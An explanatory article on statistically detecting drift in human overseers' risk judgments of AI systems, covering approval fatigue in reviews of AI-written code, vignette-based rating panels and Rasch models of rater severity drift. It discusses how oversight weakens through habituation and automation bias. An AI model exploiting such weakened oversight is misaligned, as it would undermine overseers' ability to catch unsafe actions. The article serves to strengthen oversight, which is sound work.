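# Statistical detection of drift in human overseers' risk judgments during AI interaction

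## Why overseers' risk judgments are monitored, and what counts as drift

Organisations that run AI systems often rely on people to decide whether a proposed action, or a rule for the system, is safe enough. These people may come to judge the same risks differently after months of working with the AI. Drift detection uses repeated ratings and statistical tests to check whether this has happened, when it began, and whether the AI caused it. The methods come from psychological testing, industrial quality control, econometrics and research on recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next. No published study appears to have run the whole procedure on people who oversee AI safety, so the evidence for it comes from simulation and from similar groups, such as code reviewers.

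### Where human judgment enters a safety process

An *overseer* is a person who approves or rejects an AI system's actions, or who writes, approves or revises its safety rules. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe the work as a control loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide, and then intervene or do nothing. The loop runs at several levels. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient oversees in real time, while a designer who watches for declining performance across many cases may retrain the model, and a hospital's compliance officer can order the retraining. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

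Risk assessment is the fragile step in oversight. Gaube and colleagues treat it as signal detection: the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to justify intervening. How a person interprets those cues depends on prior beliefs, experience, common biases, supporting technology, and the perceived downsides of making an error and of intervening. Working with an AI for a long time could change nearly all of these.

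Guaranteed-safe AI, a family of approaches that researchers proposed in 2024, makes the dependence on human judgment easiest to see. Its aim is AI systems that carry quantitative safety guarantees, and it has three parts:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
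- The *verifier* checks the system against both and produces a proof certificate that others can audit.

The proof therefore holds only relative to the world model and the specification. A specification might put an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing. In its simplest form it would read

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{system acts}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{nothing done}) \le \varepsilon .$$

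The verifier can establish whether a system's added risk is within the limit $\varepsilon$, but somebody has to choose $\varepsilon$. Suppose a safety board sets it at 1 in 10,000, and the world model estimates a system's added risk at 1 in 2,000. The verifier rejects the system. A year later the same board, now used to working with the system every day, raises $\varepsilon$ to 1 in 1,000. The verifier now accepts the system, whose added risk has not changed. It has worked correctly both times. A log of revisions would show the new limit, but not whether the board had learned something about the danger or had merely grown used to it.

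In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme wants teams of humans and AI systems to develop world models and specifications together, so the people who set the acceptable risk would be working closely with an AI. Ammann also wants diverse groups of stakeholders to deliberate over acceptable risks. That should reduce the effect of any one person's drift, but it would do much less against drift shared by the whole group. The programme has meanwhile become less hopeful that governments will soon agree on verified "gatekeepers" for powerful AI, and has moved money into tools for formal verification. Guaranteed-safe AI is a simple case for thinking about overseers, but it does not describe how companies release models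 today.

Current practice relies on human judgment with much less mathematical support. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, concluded in a February 2026 risk report that its model Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) traced this conclusion mainly to an internal survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tooling. The lowest answer option covered every probability below 50%, and five respondents initially chose a different one. After Anthropic contacted them, four switched to the lowest option and one never answered the question directly. According to Anthropic, the respondents had either been forecasting a different or easier threshold or had become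 more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, warned that following up only with the people who had implied more risk could bias the answers downwards, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment on outside evidence. The survey asked about capability rather than directly about risk, but it shows how people's answers can change when they are asked again about the same model.

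### Why approval records are not enough

A simpler plan would be to watch what overseers do in their ordinary work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes two signals: review time that drops while approval rates hold steady, and disagreement with the agent that becomes rarer over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity have both raised the same worry with the US government, calling approval fatigue a core vulnerability because users who get used to confirmation prompts start approving without scrutiny.

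The best data on this come from software. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The study split each reviewer's history at its midpoint. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the early half to 36.8% in the late half. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to 0.79 in the last. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so general leniency does not explain the pattern.

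Yu and colleagues interpret this as habituation, arguing that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have kept inspecting it as closely. But the agents received updates during 2025 and the study did not measure code quality directly, which weakens this inference. If the code improved, a reviewer with unchanged standards would approve more of it and find less to comment on. The comparison with human-written code does not rule out this explanation, because better agents would produce the same gap. Review time is also hard to interpret. The median delay between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions waited longer in a queue and not because reviewers read more slowly.

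Other usage data are ambiguous in the same way. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, on a study by Anthropic, reports that new users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more autonomy. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks or a better product may explain the difference.

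### The basic terms

Repeating the same cases makes it possible to tell changes in an overseer's judgment from changes in the submissions. A *vignette* is a short written case, such as "An AI agent asks for permission to delete old log files from a hospital's server", with the same wording each time an overseer sees it. A *risk judgment* is the overseer's stated estimate of how likely or how serious the harm in a described case is, or the decision to allow the proposed action. *Drift* is a lasting change in how an overseer judges the same vignettes, whatever its cause. One careless afternoon does not count, and neither does a rise in approvals that only reflects better submissions. Drift can be towards leniency, when the overseer rates the same case as less risky, or towards severity, when the overseer rates it as more risky, as might happen after an accident.

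The *induced shift* is the part of the drift that would not have occurred without the AI interaction. *Exposure* is whether an overseer works with the AI at all, and *dose* is how much, for example in hours a week.

None of these terms implies a mistake, because the facts that bear on a vignette can change while its wording stays fixed. An overseer might put the chance of serious harm from the log deletion at 60 out of 100, then learn over some months with the agent that it reliably checks for a backup first. If the overseer's rating falls to 35 and that is closer to the truth, the drift is an improvement. It is also an induced shift, because the overseer learned about the backup check by working with the AI.

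The same fall in ratings can have less welcome causes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information, and notes that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and the user's accountability. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* argues that overseers also lose competence because the AI now does the work they used to practise on, as with a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and writes none. Lost competence could just as well scatter the ratings as lower them, making individual judgments worse without changing the average. Statistics can detect a shift and perhaps attribute it, but deciding whether it is unwanted requires a further standard, which some recommender-system research tries to supply.

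### Three questions and one missing quantity

Let $Y_{ijt}$ stand for the rating that overseer $i$ gives to vignette $j$ at time $t$. A monitoring programme can ask three things about these numbers:

1. Did the judgments change? That is, do an overseer's later ratings of the same vignettes differ from the earlier ones by more than the ordinary noise in ratings?
2. When did they change?
3. Would they have changed without the AI?

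An organisation can answer the first two questions, at least in principle, from the ratings of the overseers it is worried about. The question about the AI is different because it involves ratings that nobody gave. Each exposed overseer has two possible ratings of a vignette in a given week: $Y_{ijt}(1)$, the rating after working with the AI, and $Y_{ijt}(0)$, the rating the same person would have given that week had they never worked with it. The induced shift is $Y_{ijt}(1) - Y_{ijt}(0)$. For an exposed overseer, the records contain only $Y_{ijt}(1)$. The other rating is the *counterfactual*, and more data on that overseer cannot reveal it directly. Where the dose matters, $Y_{ijt}(d)$ can stand for the rating after $d$ hours a week with the AI, and then all but one of the possible ratings are missing.

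Take a time $t_0$ before exposure and a time $t_1$ after it, and suppose that the mere prospect of the AI had not yet affected anyone's ratings at $t_0$. The change that the records show then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Y_{ijt_1}(1) - Y_{ijt_0}(0)}_{\text{observed change}} = \underbrace{Y_{ijt_1}(1) - Y_{ijt_1}(0)}_{\text{induced shift}} + \underbrace{Y_{ijt_1}(0) - Y_{ijt_0}(0)}_{\text{change without the AI}}$$

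The last term would include the effects of new company guidance, an accident in the news or growing familiarity with the vignettes. The two parts can also cancel out. If working with the AI lowers an overseer's ratings by 3 points while a well-publicised accident raises them by 3, the recorded ratings stay the same even though the AI has had an effect.

### The example panel

The *example panel* is an invented data set of 60 overseers, of whom 30 start working with an AI in week 13 and 30 never do. Each overseer rates 6 of 24 vignettes a week for the chance of serious harm, on a scale from 0 to 100, and so covers the full set every four weeks. A single rating has an error with a standard deviation of 12 points, so the same person, with no change of mind, will often rate the same vignette 10 points higher or lower on another day. Between weeks 9–12 and weeks 33–36, the mean rating falls by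 4 points among the exposed overseers and by 1 point among the unexposed.

A fall of 4 points would matter in practice, because an overseer who allows every action rated below 30 would now let through actions that used to score between 30 and 34. But we cannot answer any of the three questions from this figure alone.

Noise in the ratings limits how small a change can be detected. One overseer gives 24 ratings in each four-week window, so the mean for a window has a standard error of $12/\sqrt{24} \approx 2.4$ points, and the difference between two windows has a standard error of about 3.5. A 4-point fall for one person is therefore barely larger than chance would often produce. Averaged over 30 overseers, the standard error of the difference shrinks to about 0.6 if the errors are independent, so chance errors in the ratings become a poor explanation for the same fall. The group mean doesn't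 show whether all 30 overseers dropped by 4 points or 10 dropped by 12 and the rest didn't change. It also doesn't show whether overseers now see less danger or see the same danger but rate it lower.

The timing of the change is equally uncertain. The 4-point difference could come from a sudden drop in week 13, a slow decline over the following months, or a step down in week 25, when the company issued new guidance. It could also come from a decline that began in week 5, long before anyone changed the AI.

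The shift induced by the AI depends on how the exposed overseers' ratings would have changed without it. If their ratings would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the induced shift is a fall of 3 points. If they would have fallen by 4, it is zero, and if they would have risen by 2, it is a fall of 6. The 1-point fall among the unexposed overseers supports the first figure, but only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same average amount.

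## Asking overseers to rate the same cases repeatedly

Sociologists use the *factorial survey* to study how people weigh several considerations at once, and the method also suits the monitoring of overseers. The researcher picks a few features of a situation, gives each feature two or more levels, and combines the levels into short written descriptions for people to rate. Because the features vary independently, the ratings show how much weight people give to each.

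### Building the set of vignettes

For an AI agent's proposed actions, the obvious features to vary are the severity of the possible harm, its probability, whether someone could reverse the action, and the quality of the evidence that it is safe. Three levels of severity and two of each other feature give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, the size of the set in the example panel. Designs with more features or levels soon produce more vignettes than one person can rate. Atzmüller and Steiner (2010), in *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research*, describe giving each respondent a subset that is either drawn at random or selected systematically according to an experimental design. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, used systematic selection in a survey of German employers, dividing 144 fictitious job applicants into 18 sets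 of eight.

The hospital case from the previous section could become this vignette:

> An AI agent maintains the servers of a 400-bed hospital. The disk that holds the medication-ordering system is 94% full, and the agent asks for permission to delete log files older than 90 days. Last year, 2 of 40 similar clean-ups at other hospitals stopped a program that staff needed. The agent has searched the configuration files and found no program that uses these logs, but it has not tried the deletion on a copy of the server. The hospital keeps no backup of the logs. If the ordering system stops, nurses will have to order medicines on paper until engineers repair it.
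>
> How likely is it that a patient will come to serious harm within seven days because of this deletion? Serious harm means death or an injury that needs further treatment. (0 = impossible, 100 = certain)
>
> Would you allow the deletion as proposed? (yes / no)

Other versions would change one or more of the features. The disk could hold outpatient appointments instead of medication orders, the record could be 2 failures in 400, the agent could have tested the deletion on a copy, or the hospital could keep a nightly backup. The text gives a record of earlier clean-ups rather than the chance of harm, because an overseer would copy a stated chance into the answer. Varying the features also helps explain later changes in ratings. If ratings fall only where the agent has tested its own plan, overseers have probably come to trust its tests.

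Most vignettes should lie near the point where overseers switch from allowing to refusing. Ratings near either end of the scale, such as 3 or 97, have almost no room to drift further toward that end. Drift also changes decisions mainly near the switching point. For example, an overseer might allow every action rated below 30 and make normally distributed errors of the panel's size, 12 points. If this overseer's average rating of a vignette drops from 32 to 28, they will allow the action 57% of the time instead of 43%. A drop from 70 to 66 leaves approvals at practically zero.

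Close cases are noisier, however. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, participants made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, but only 86–88% for controversial pairs. A participant's answers were less stable the closer the two patients ranked under the priorities implied by that participant's other choices. A sensible set of repeated cases therefore also includes a few clear ones, where even a small change in ratings would be surprising.

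Writers are poor at guessing which cases are close. Boerstler and colleagues designed three pairs to be controversial in their first study, but only one divided participants as much as they intended. An organisation can solve this with a pilot in which people outside the panel rate a larger pool of candidate vignettes. It then keeps the vignettes that readers understand in the same way and whose ratings fall in the right range.

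### Choosing a response format

Probability ratings from 0 to 100 can capture small changes, and researchers can check them against events. Printing the scale is better than letting people pick their own numbers. Sauer, Auspurg and Hinz (2020), in *Designing Multi-Factorial Survey Experiments*, had 408 students rate 20 vignettes each, and open scales produced more missing values and other problems than rating scales did. An ordered scale, such as one from 1 for "negligible risk" to 7 for "extreme risk", is easier for people who dislike probabilities. But one overseer may call a 5% chance moderate while another reserves the word for 30%, and a drop of half a step doesn't correspond to a definite change in perceived risk. With either format, overseers can change how they use the scale without changing their minds about the danger.

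An allow-or-refuse answer is closest to the overseer's actual work, but it discards information. The yes-or-no format is most sensitive for the vignette whose average falls from 32 to 28, and even there the panel would need about 1.6 times as many answers to detect the change as reliably as with the 0–100 scale. It would need many more for vignettes far from the boundary.

The remaining option is to show two cases side by side and ask which is riskier. This format has done well in one comparison with real decisions, discussed below, but it can't detect a general shift towards leniency, which is a serious weakness for measuring drift. If an overseer comes to rate every case 4 points lower, the order of the cases stays the same, so the choices do too. Paired choices can still reveal other changes, such as a change in the weight given to reversibility.

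In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found across six studies with 719 participants that people's view of which of two actions was more moral could reverse depending on how they were asked. An organisation that switches question format halfway through could therefore mistake the effect of the switch for drift. Asking for both a probability and a decision in every round, as the hospital vignette does, avoids the need to switch.

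### How much ratings vary when nothing has happened

People often rate the same case differently a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.66. About 49% of ratings changed, and those that changed moved by an average of 1.93 points. Of all ratings, 14% crossed the midpoint, from "should" to "should not" or back.

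Counting unchanged ratings as zero, the average change was about 0.95 points on a scale whose ends are six points apart, or 16 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 14 points would produce an average change of that size. By this rough check, the standard deviation of 12 points assumed for the example panel is plausible, if slightly optimistic.

Helzer and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, also found a correlation of 0.66 between two sessions in which 122 adults gave yes-or-no answers to five dilemmas. They first averaged each person's answers over the dilemmas, which removes some noise, so the single answers were probably less stable than the averages.

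Much of this variation seems to be noise rather than reconsideration. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of their participants back for a third round. A considered change of mind ought to last, but people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again. Only 16% said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them.

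Some slower change also occurs without any intervention. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, and on average people went against their own usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and a person's models matched slightly less the further apart the sessions were (correlation −0.12). Many participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. This could reflect tiredness or a more settled view, and Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot show which. Overseers could help distinguish the two by writing a one-line reason for one rating each week.

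These participants were all lay people making moral judgments over days or weeks. Professionals who estimate risks over many months could be more or less consistent, so an organisation has to measure the noise in its own panel's ratings.

### Baseline rounds, rotation and averaging

In the example panel, overseers rate the full set three times in the twelve weeks before exposure. A single round could not show whether ratings were already falling, or how much one person's ratings usually vary. The first round may be unusually noisy. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's data, the average correlation rose from 0.66 between the first two rounds to 0.74 between the second and third, though it may have risen because less careful participants dropped out. Treating weeks 1–4 as practice is a reasonable precaution.

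Asking many questions reduces error because the ratings can be averaged. If the errors are independent, quadrupling the number of ratings halves the standard error, which falls from 12 points for one rating to $12/\sqrt{6} \approx 4.9$ for the average of a week's six and about 2.4 for the average of a full round of 24.

Independence is a strong assumption, because an overseer who slept badly or has just read about an accident may rate everything a little higher that day. Suppose these daily moods have a standard deviation of 4 points, included in the total of 12. If an overseer rates all 24 vignettes in one sitting, the same mood affects every rating, and the standard error of the average is about 4.6 points. If the overseer rates six a week for four weeks, the four moods partly cancel out, and the standard error falls to about 3.1. This is a good reason to spread a round over several weeks,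 besides the lighter workload.

When sets rotate weekly, an overseer's averages for weeks 13 and 14 are not directly comparable, because they come from different vignettes. The organisation can compare the ratings of each set of six with earlier ratings of the same set. It should also make the four sets alike, with two vignettes at each level of severity and three at each level of the other features. Different overseers should start with different sets. Otherwise an accident reported in week 20 would affect everyone's ratings of the same six vignettes, and the change would seem specific to those cases. The order within each week should be random, as Sauer and colleagues recommend.

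Overseers should rate the vignettes without the AI. If the agent's own risk estimate is on the screen, a lower rating may reflect only that estimate and disappear when it is removed. To keep the conditions the same, overseers should rate in a separate tool, at a fixed time before the week's work with the agent begins. Unexposed overseers should use the same tool at the same time.

### Faults of repetition and their remedies

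Overseers may remember their earlier answers. Schwarz, Revilla and Weber (2020), in *Memory Effects in Repeated Survey Questions*, repeated a question after about 20 minutes. They found that 60% of respondents could correctly reproduce their earlier answer, and estimated that 17% did so from memory. A task intended to interfere with recall did not reduce the memory effect. Rettig and Struminskaya (2023), in *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys*, found that most respondents could not remember their answers after four months or more.

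The four-week gap in the example panel lies between these intervals, so it is hard to judge how likely overseers are to remember their earlier ratings. *Memory Effects* (Rettig, Höhne and Blom, 2022) reports that people recalled answers about their beliefs less well than answers about their behaviour, and moderate answers less well than extreme ones. Risk estimates near a decision boundary are moderate beliefs, so overseers may be less likely to remember them. But a story about a hospital's servers is probably more memorable than an ordinary survey question.

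When overseers remember their earlier ratings and repeat them, drift looks smaller or later than it is. If they did this for 17% of the vignettes, a true fall of 4 points between rounds would at first appear as a fall of 3.3. Wanting to look consistent has the same effect. Overseers should therefore not see their earlier ratings, and managers should not treat a changed answer as a mistake.

One remedy is to write parallel versions, which keep the features of a case but change its surface details. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong changed the characters' names between the first two rounds for this reason. But overseers may find a parallel version slightly more alarming than the original. If everyone rates the original first, that difference will look like drift, so half the overseers should start with the parallel version.

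Fresh cases offer another check because overseers have no earlier answers to remember. The example panel could add a seventh vignette each week from a reserve, in a random order for each overseer, so that every fresh case reaches some people early and others late. If ratings of fresh cases fell by 4 points while ratings of the fixed ones barely moved, memory or a wish for consistency would probably be keeping the fixed ratings steady.

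*Panel conditioning* occurs when taking part in a survey changes the respondents or their answers. Kraemer (2022) lists three mechanisms: the questions make people reflect, people give more socially desirable answers, or they take mental shortcuts to save effort. Short gaps between rounds make conditioning more likely. The research organisation NORC notes that people may answer more accurately when they have had time to think about a topic. But an overseer who has considered the hospital's missing backup nine times may also become more careful about backups at work, in which case the monitoring has changed the judgment it was supposed to measure.

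The evidence on the size of the problem is mixed. Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* reports little sign of such errors in its large American panel. That finding may not apply to overseers who rate the same 24 cases every four weeks, because ordinary opinion panels do not repeat material in this way.

To measure conditioning directly, an organisation can randomly choose a group of overseers to rate the vignettes only late in the programme. Suppose ten additional overseers with the same AI exposure rate the set for the first time in weeks 33–36. If their average matches that of the 30 experienced raters, conditioning has probably had little effect. The check is weak with so few people, because the first-time raters have no earlier ratings for comparison. If overseers' personal averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference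 between the two groups has a standard error of about 3.8 points. That is almost as large as the observed fall in the panel's ratings, so ruling out a modest effect would require a much larger late group.

Fatigue is easier to prevent. Studies by Keswani and colleagues and by Boerstler and colleagues asked for 60 choices per session, and many people gave up. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, only 29 of 82 recruits gave all 600 answers. Employers in Forster and Neugebauer's survey spent about 31 seconds on each vignette, so rating six vignettes a week at that pace would take about three minutes. An occasional case with an obvious answer can catch people who have stopped reading. Speed alone is a poor warning sign, because Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice.

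### When the facts behind a fixed text change

The right answer to a vignette can change while its wording stays fixed, for example if agents become much better at searching configuration files. Writers can reduce this problem by including more of the relevant facts, such as the agent's record in the hospital case, but they cannot specify everything. Keeping a dated log of outside events, including new models, accidents and changes in company guidance, also helps. Some vignettes can have a second version in which a human technician proposes the same deletion after the same checks. If ratings fall for the agent but stay the same for the technician, the change concerns AI agents rather than hospital servers or risk in general, though it could still be a justified response to better agents.

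### Whether vignette answers match real decisions

An overseer might rate the vignettes just as before and still approve more in practice, or the reverse. Studies of other decisions conflict on how closely vignette responses match real behaviour. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, compared survey answers with real votes on whether immigrants should become citizens. When respondents judged two immigrants side by side, the estimated effects of the immigrants' characteristics were, on average, within 2 percentage points of those in the real votes.

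Forster and Neugebauer's result was much less encouraging. They sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers offering apprenticeships, and eight weeks later asked the same employers to rate nearly identical applicants in a survey, which 480 completed. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by 7 percentage points in the field experiment but made no difference in the survey. The results also differed for applicants who had dropped out of college, a less sensitive feature where a wish to appear unprejudiced is less likely to explain the mismatch. Employers marked these applicants down by 5 points in the survey, but in the field experiment they did slightly better than others, though not significantly so. Excluding respondents who answered quickly or tended to give socially desirable answers did not improve the match.

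Forster and Neugebauer's study is the more worrying precedent for overseers, because it tested the same employers with closely matched materials. The overall invitation rates were similar, at 54% for the real applications and 59% in the survey, so comparing only the averages would have missed that different factors drove the decisions. Neither study followed people over time. Drift monitoring could still work despite a constant gap between vignettes and practice, as long as the two change together, but whether they do is untested for overseers.

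An organisation can test this by copying the German design. It would tell overseers that test requests will appear in the ordinary approval queue, but not when, and then add a few harmless ones with features matched to the vignettes. Using requests built to the same pattern early and late in the year would show whether overseers whose vignette ratings fell also began to approve more requests.

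## Separating a changed judgment from a changed use of the rating scale

Suppose an overseer rates the hospital log deletion at 60 in spring and at 50 in autumn, and the lower rating persists. The overseer may now see less danger in the deletion. Or they may see the same danger but use the numbers differently, perhaps because colleagues reserve ratings above 50 for near-certain disasters. Or they may have become worse at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones, so that their ratings cluster near the middle of the scale.

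Comparing ratings across a set of vignettes can partly separate these explanations, which a single vignette cannot do. When an overseer distinguishes cases less well, ratings of dangerous cases fall and ratings of harmless ones rise. A vignette rated 80 might drop to 65 while one rated 20 rises to 35, leaving the average unchanged. If every rating instead falls by 10 points, the overseer probably still distinguishes the cases as well as before, but may either perceive less danger or be using the scale differently.

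The allow-or-refuse question that follows each rating helps distinguish a changed judgment from a changed use of the scale. For example, an overseer might allow every action rated below 30 and later start rating every action 10 points lower. If they now see less danger, they will start allowing actions they used to rate between 30 and 40. If they have only relabelled the scale, they will allow the same actions as before, and the rating at which they start refusing will drop from 30 to 20. The check can still fail if an overseer sees less danger but has also become less willing to accept it, because that would produce the same pattern as relabelling.

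### Raters and cases in one model

Educational testing has a similar problem, because an essay's score depends partly on who marks it. The *many-facet Rasch model*, which Linacre introduced in 1989, estimates the quality of every essay and the strictness of every examiner from the same table of scores. For overseers, vignettes take the place of the essays. On a scale with scores from 1 to $K$, the probability that overseer $r$ gives vignette $j$ the score $k$ is

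$$P_{jrk} = \frac{\exp \sum_{m=1}^{k} (\theta_j - \beta_r - d_m)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} \exp \sum_{m=1}^{l} (\theta_j - \beta_r - d_m)} .$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the riskiness of the vignette, $\beta_r$ is the rater's *severity*, and $d_m$ is the difficulty of the step from score $m-1$ to score $m$. The formula becomes simpler for two neighbouring scores:

$$\ln \frac{P_{jrk}}{P_{jr,k-1}} = \theta_j - \beta_r - d_k .$$

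If a vignette has a riskiness of 1 and the step from 3 to 4 has a difficulty of 0.5, an overseer with $\beta_r = 0$ is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.6$ times as likely to answer 4 as 3. For an overseer with $\beta_r = 1$, the ratio is $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.6$, so 3 is more likely than 4.

The name of $\beta_r$, "severity", is misleading on a risk scale, because a severe examiner gives low scores but a low risk score is the lenient answer. When software for this model reports that an overseer's "severity" has risen, the overseer has drifted towards leniency.

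The basic model treats $\beta_r$ as constant. To study *rater severity drift*, researchers replace it with $\beta_{rt}$, a separate value for each rater at each time:

$$\ln \frac{P_{jrtk}}{P_{jrt,k-1}} = \theta_j - \beta_{rt} - d_k .$$

A simpler version gives each rater a constant severity and adds one time effect shared by all raters. It estimates only the average change, not each rater's own change.

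Rasch models need a limited number of ordered scores, and a scale from 0 to 100 has too many. Cutting it into five bands of 20 points solves this but hides a fall from 58 to 42, because both ratings lie in the same band. Zupanc and Štrumbelj (2018), in *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability*, treat scores as numbers instead. In their model, a rater's impression of an essay is

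$$y^*_{jr} = l_j + b_r + \varepsilon_{jr},$$

where $l_j$ is the essay's true quality, $b_r$ is the rater's bias, and $\varepsilon_{jr}$ is random noise whose size differs between raters. The recorded score is this impression, rounded to a whole number and kept within the limits of the scale. This suits probability ratings better, though the sign is the other way round: a lenient overseer has a negative $b_r$. An analyst could let $b_r$ change over time as well, but Zupanc and Štrumbelj found that a joint model of their five years of data took too much computation.

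### Letting severity change gradually

Over 36 weeks, the example panel produces nine rounds for each of 60 overseers, or 540 values of $\beta_{rt}$, each with only 24 ratings behind it. Estimating them separately wastes information, because an overseer who was lenient last month will probably be lenient this month too. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, builds this expectation into the model in four steps:

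1. Each rater's first severity, $\beta_{r1}$, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Each later severity comes from a normal distribution centred on the same rater's previous one: $\beta_{rt} \sim N(\beta_{r,t-1}, \sigma_r)$.
3. The standard deviation $\sigma_r$ differs between raters and summarises how much each one drifts. A rater with $\sigma_r$ near zero is stable.
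4. Each $\sigma_r$ comes from a log-normal distribution. Its setting, $\mu_\sigma$, expresses how much drift the analyst expects before seeing the data.

The model then combines these expectations with the ratings. If an overseer's ratings suggest an unusual severity in one round, the model pulls that round's estimate towards those of the neighbouring rounds, more strongly when there are few ratings.

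In simulations with 100 to 500 examinees and five or ten raters, linking each severity to the previous one reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.244 to 0.165, on a scale where raters' first severities have a standard deviation of 1. The reduction was larger when only two raters marked each examinee, from 0.401 to 0.277. Uto generated these data from the model itself, which favours the model, and real overseers may not drift as it assumes.

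The choice of $\mu_\sigma$ also matters when data are sparse. With a setting of −5, which gives strong drift a very low prior probability, the estimates smoothed away much of the true change. With a setting of 0, stable raters appeared to fluctuate. Uto's default of −2 did better than either and fit real data best. For an organisation that monitors overseers, a strong expectation of stability is the more dangerous mistake, because it would hide the drift the organisation is trying to detect. It makes sense to run the analysis with several settings and report whether the conclusion changes.

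The real data came from 134 essays by Japanese university students. Ten raters marked them over four days, a quarter of the essays each day, in a different random order for each rater. Uto then recruited five more raters and told three of them to drift on purpose. The table gives the estimates for these three and for two of the ordinary raters.

| Rater | Instruction | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | $\sigma_r$ |
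|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | −0.71 | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.72 | 0.10 |
| 4 | None | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.56 | −0.36 | 0.37 |
| 11 | Become stricter | −1.19 | −1.06 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| 12 | Become more lenient | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.19 | −0.03 | 0.33 |
| 13 | Alternate | −0.35 | 0.16 | −0.68 | 0.17 | 0.72 |

The model recovered all three instructed patterns, but $\sigma_r$ alone would be a poor way to detect drift. Rater 4, who had no instruction to drift, has a higher value than rater 12, who steadily became more lenient, because $\sigma_r$ measures the size of the moves but not their direction. Slow drift is even easier to miss. An overseer who moved by 0.1 in the same direction at each of the panel's eight steps would end up 0.8 from the starting point but have a $\sigma_r$ of about 0.1, like the most stable essay raters. An analyst should therefore look at the whole trajectory,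 especially the difference between the baseline and the latest rounds.

Uto's model can also separate severity from some habits in using the scale, because each rater has their own step difficulties $d_{rm}$. The remaining two instructed raters were told to give mainly the scores 2, 3 and 4, or mainly 1, 3 and 5. The model captured both habits and correctly showed the raters' severity as stable. But it assumes that such habits stay constant, so if an overseer began to avoid high numbers halfway through the year, part of that change could look like growing leniency.

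### The previous case and the ability to discriminate

A rating may also depend on what the overseer has just read. After a vignette about an agent with access to a power grid, the deletion of old log files may seem trivial. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, add this effect and let *discrimination*, the ability to tell cases apart, change over a sequence of ratings. For a single question, a simplified form of their model is

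$$\ln \frac{P^t_{jrk}}{P^t_{jr,k-1}} = \phi_r^t \, (\theta_j - \beta_r - \eta_r^t - d_k), \qquad \eta_r^t \sim N(\rho_r \theta^{t-1}, \omega_r^2),$$

where $t$ is the position of the case in the rater's sequence and $\theta^{t-1}$ is the riskiness of the case just before it. If $\rho_r$ is positive, the rater tends to give a lower score after a risky case. The variance $\omega_r^2$ shows how inconsistently the rater treats different cases apart from this effect.

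The multiplier $\phi_r^t$ is the discrimination. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, a given difference in riskiness has half as much effect on the log-odds of a higher score. Mignemi and colleagues give each rater their own level of discrimination and add a smooth curve over the sequence, shared by all raters. The curve could rise as raters warm up and fall as they tire.

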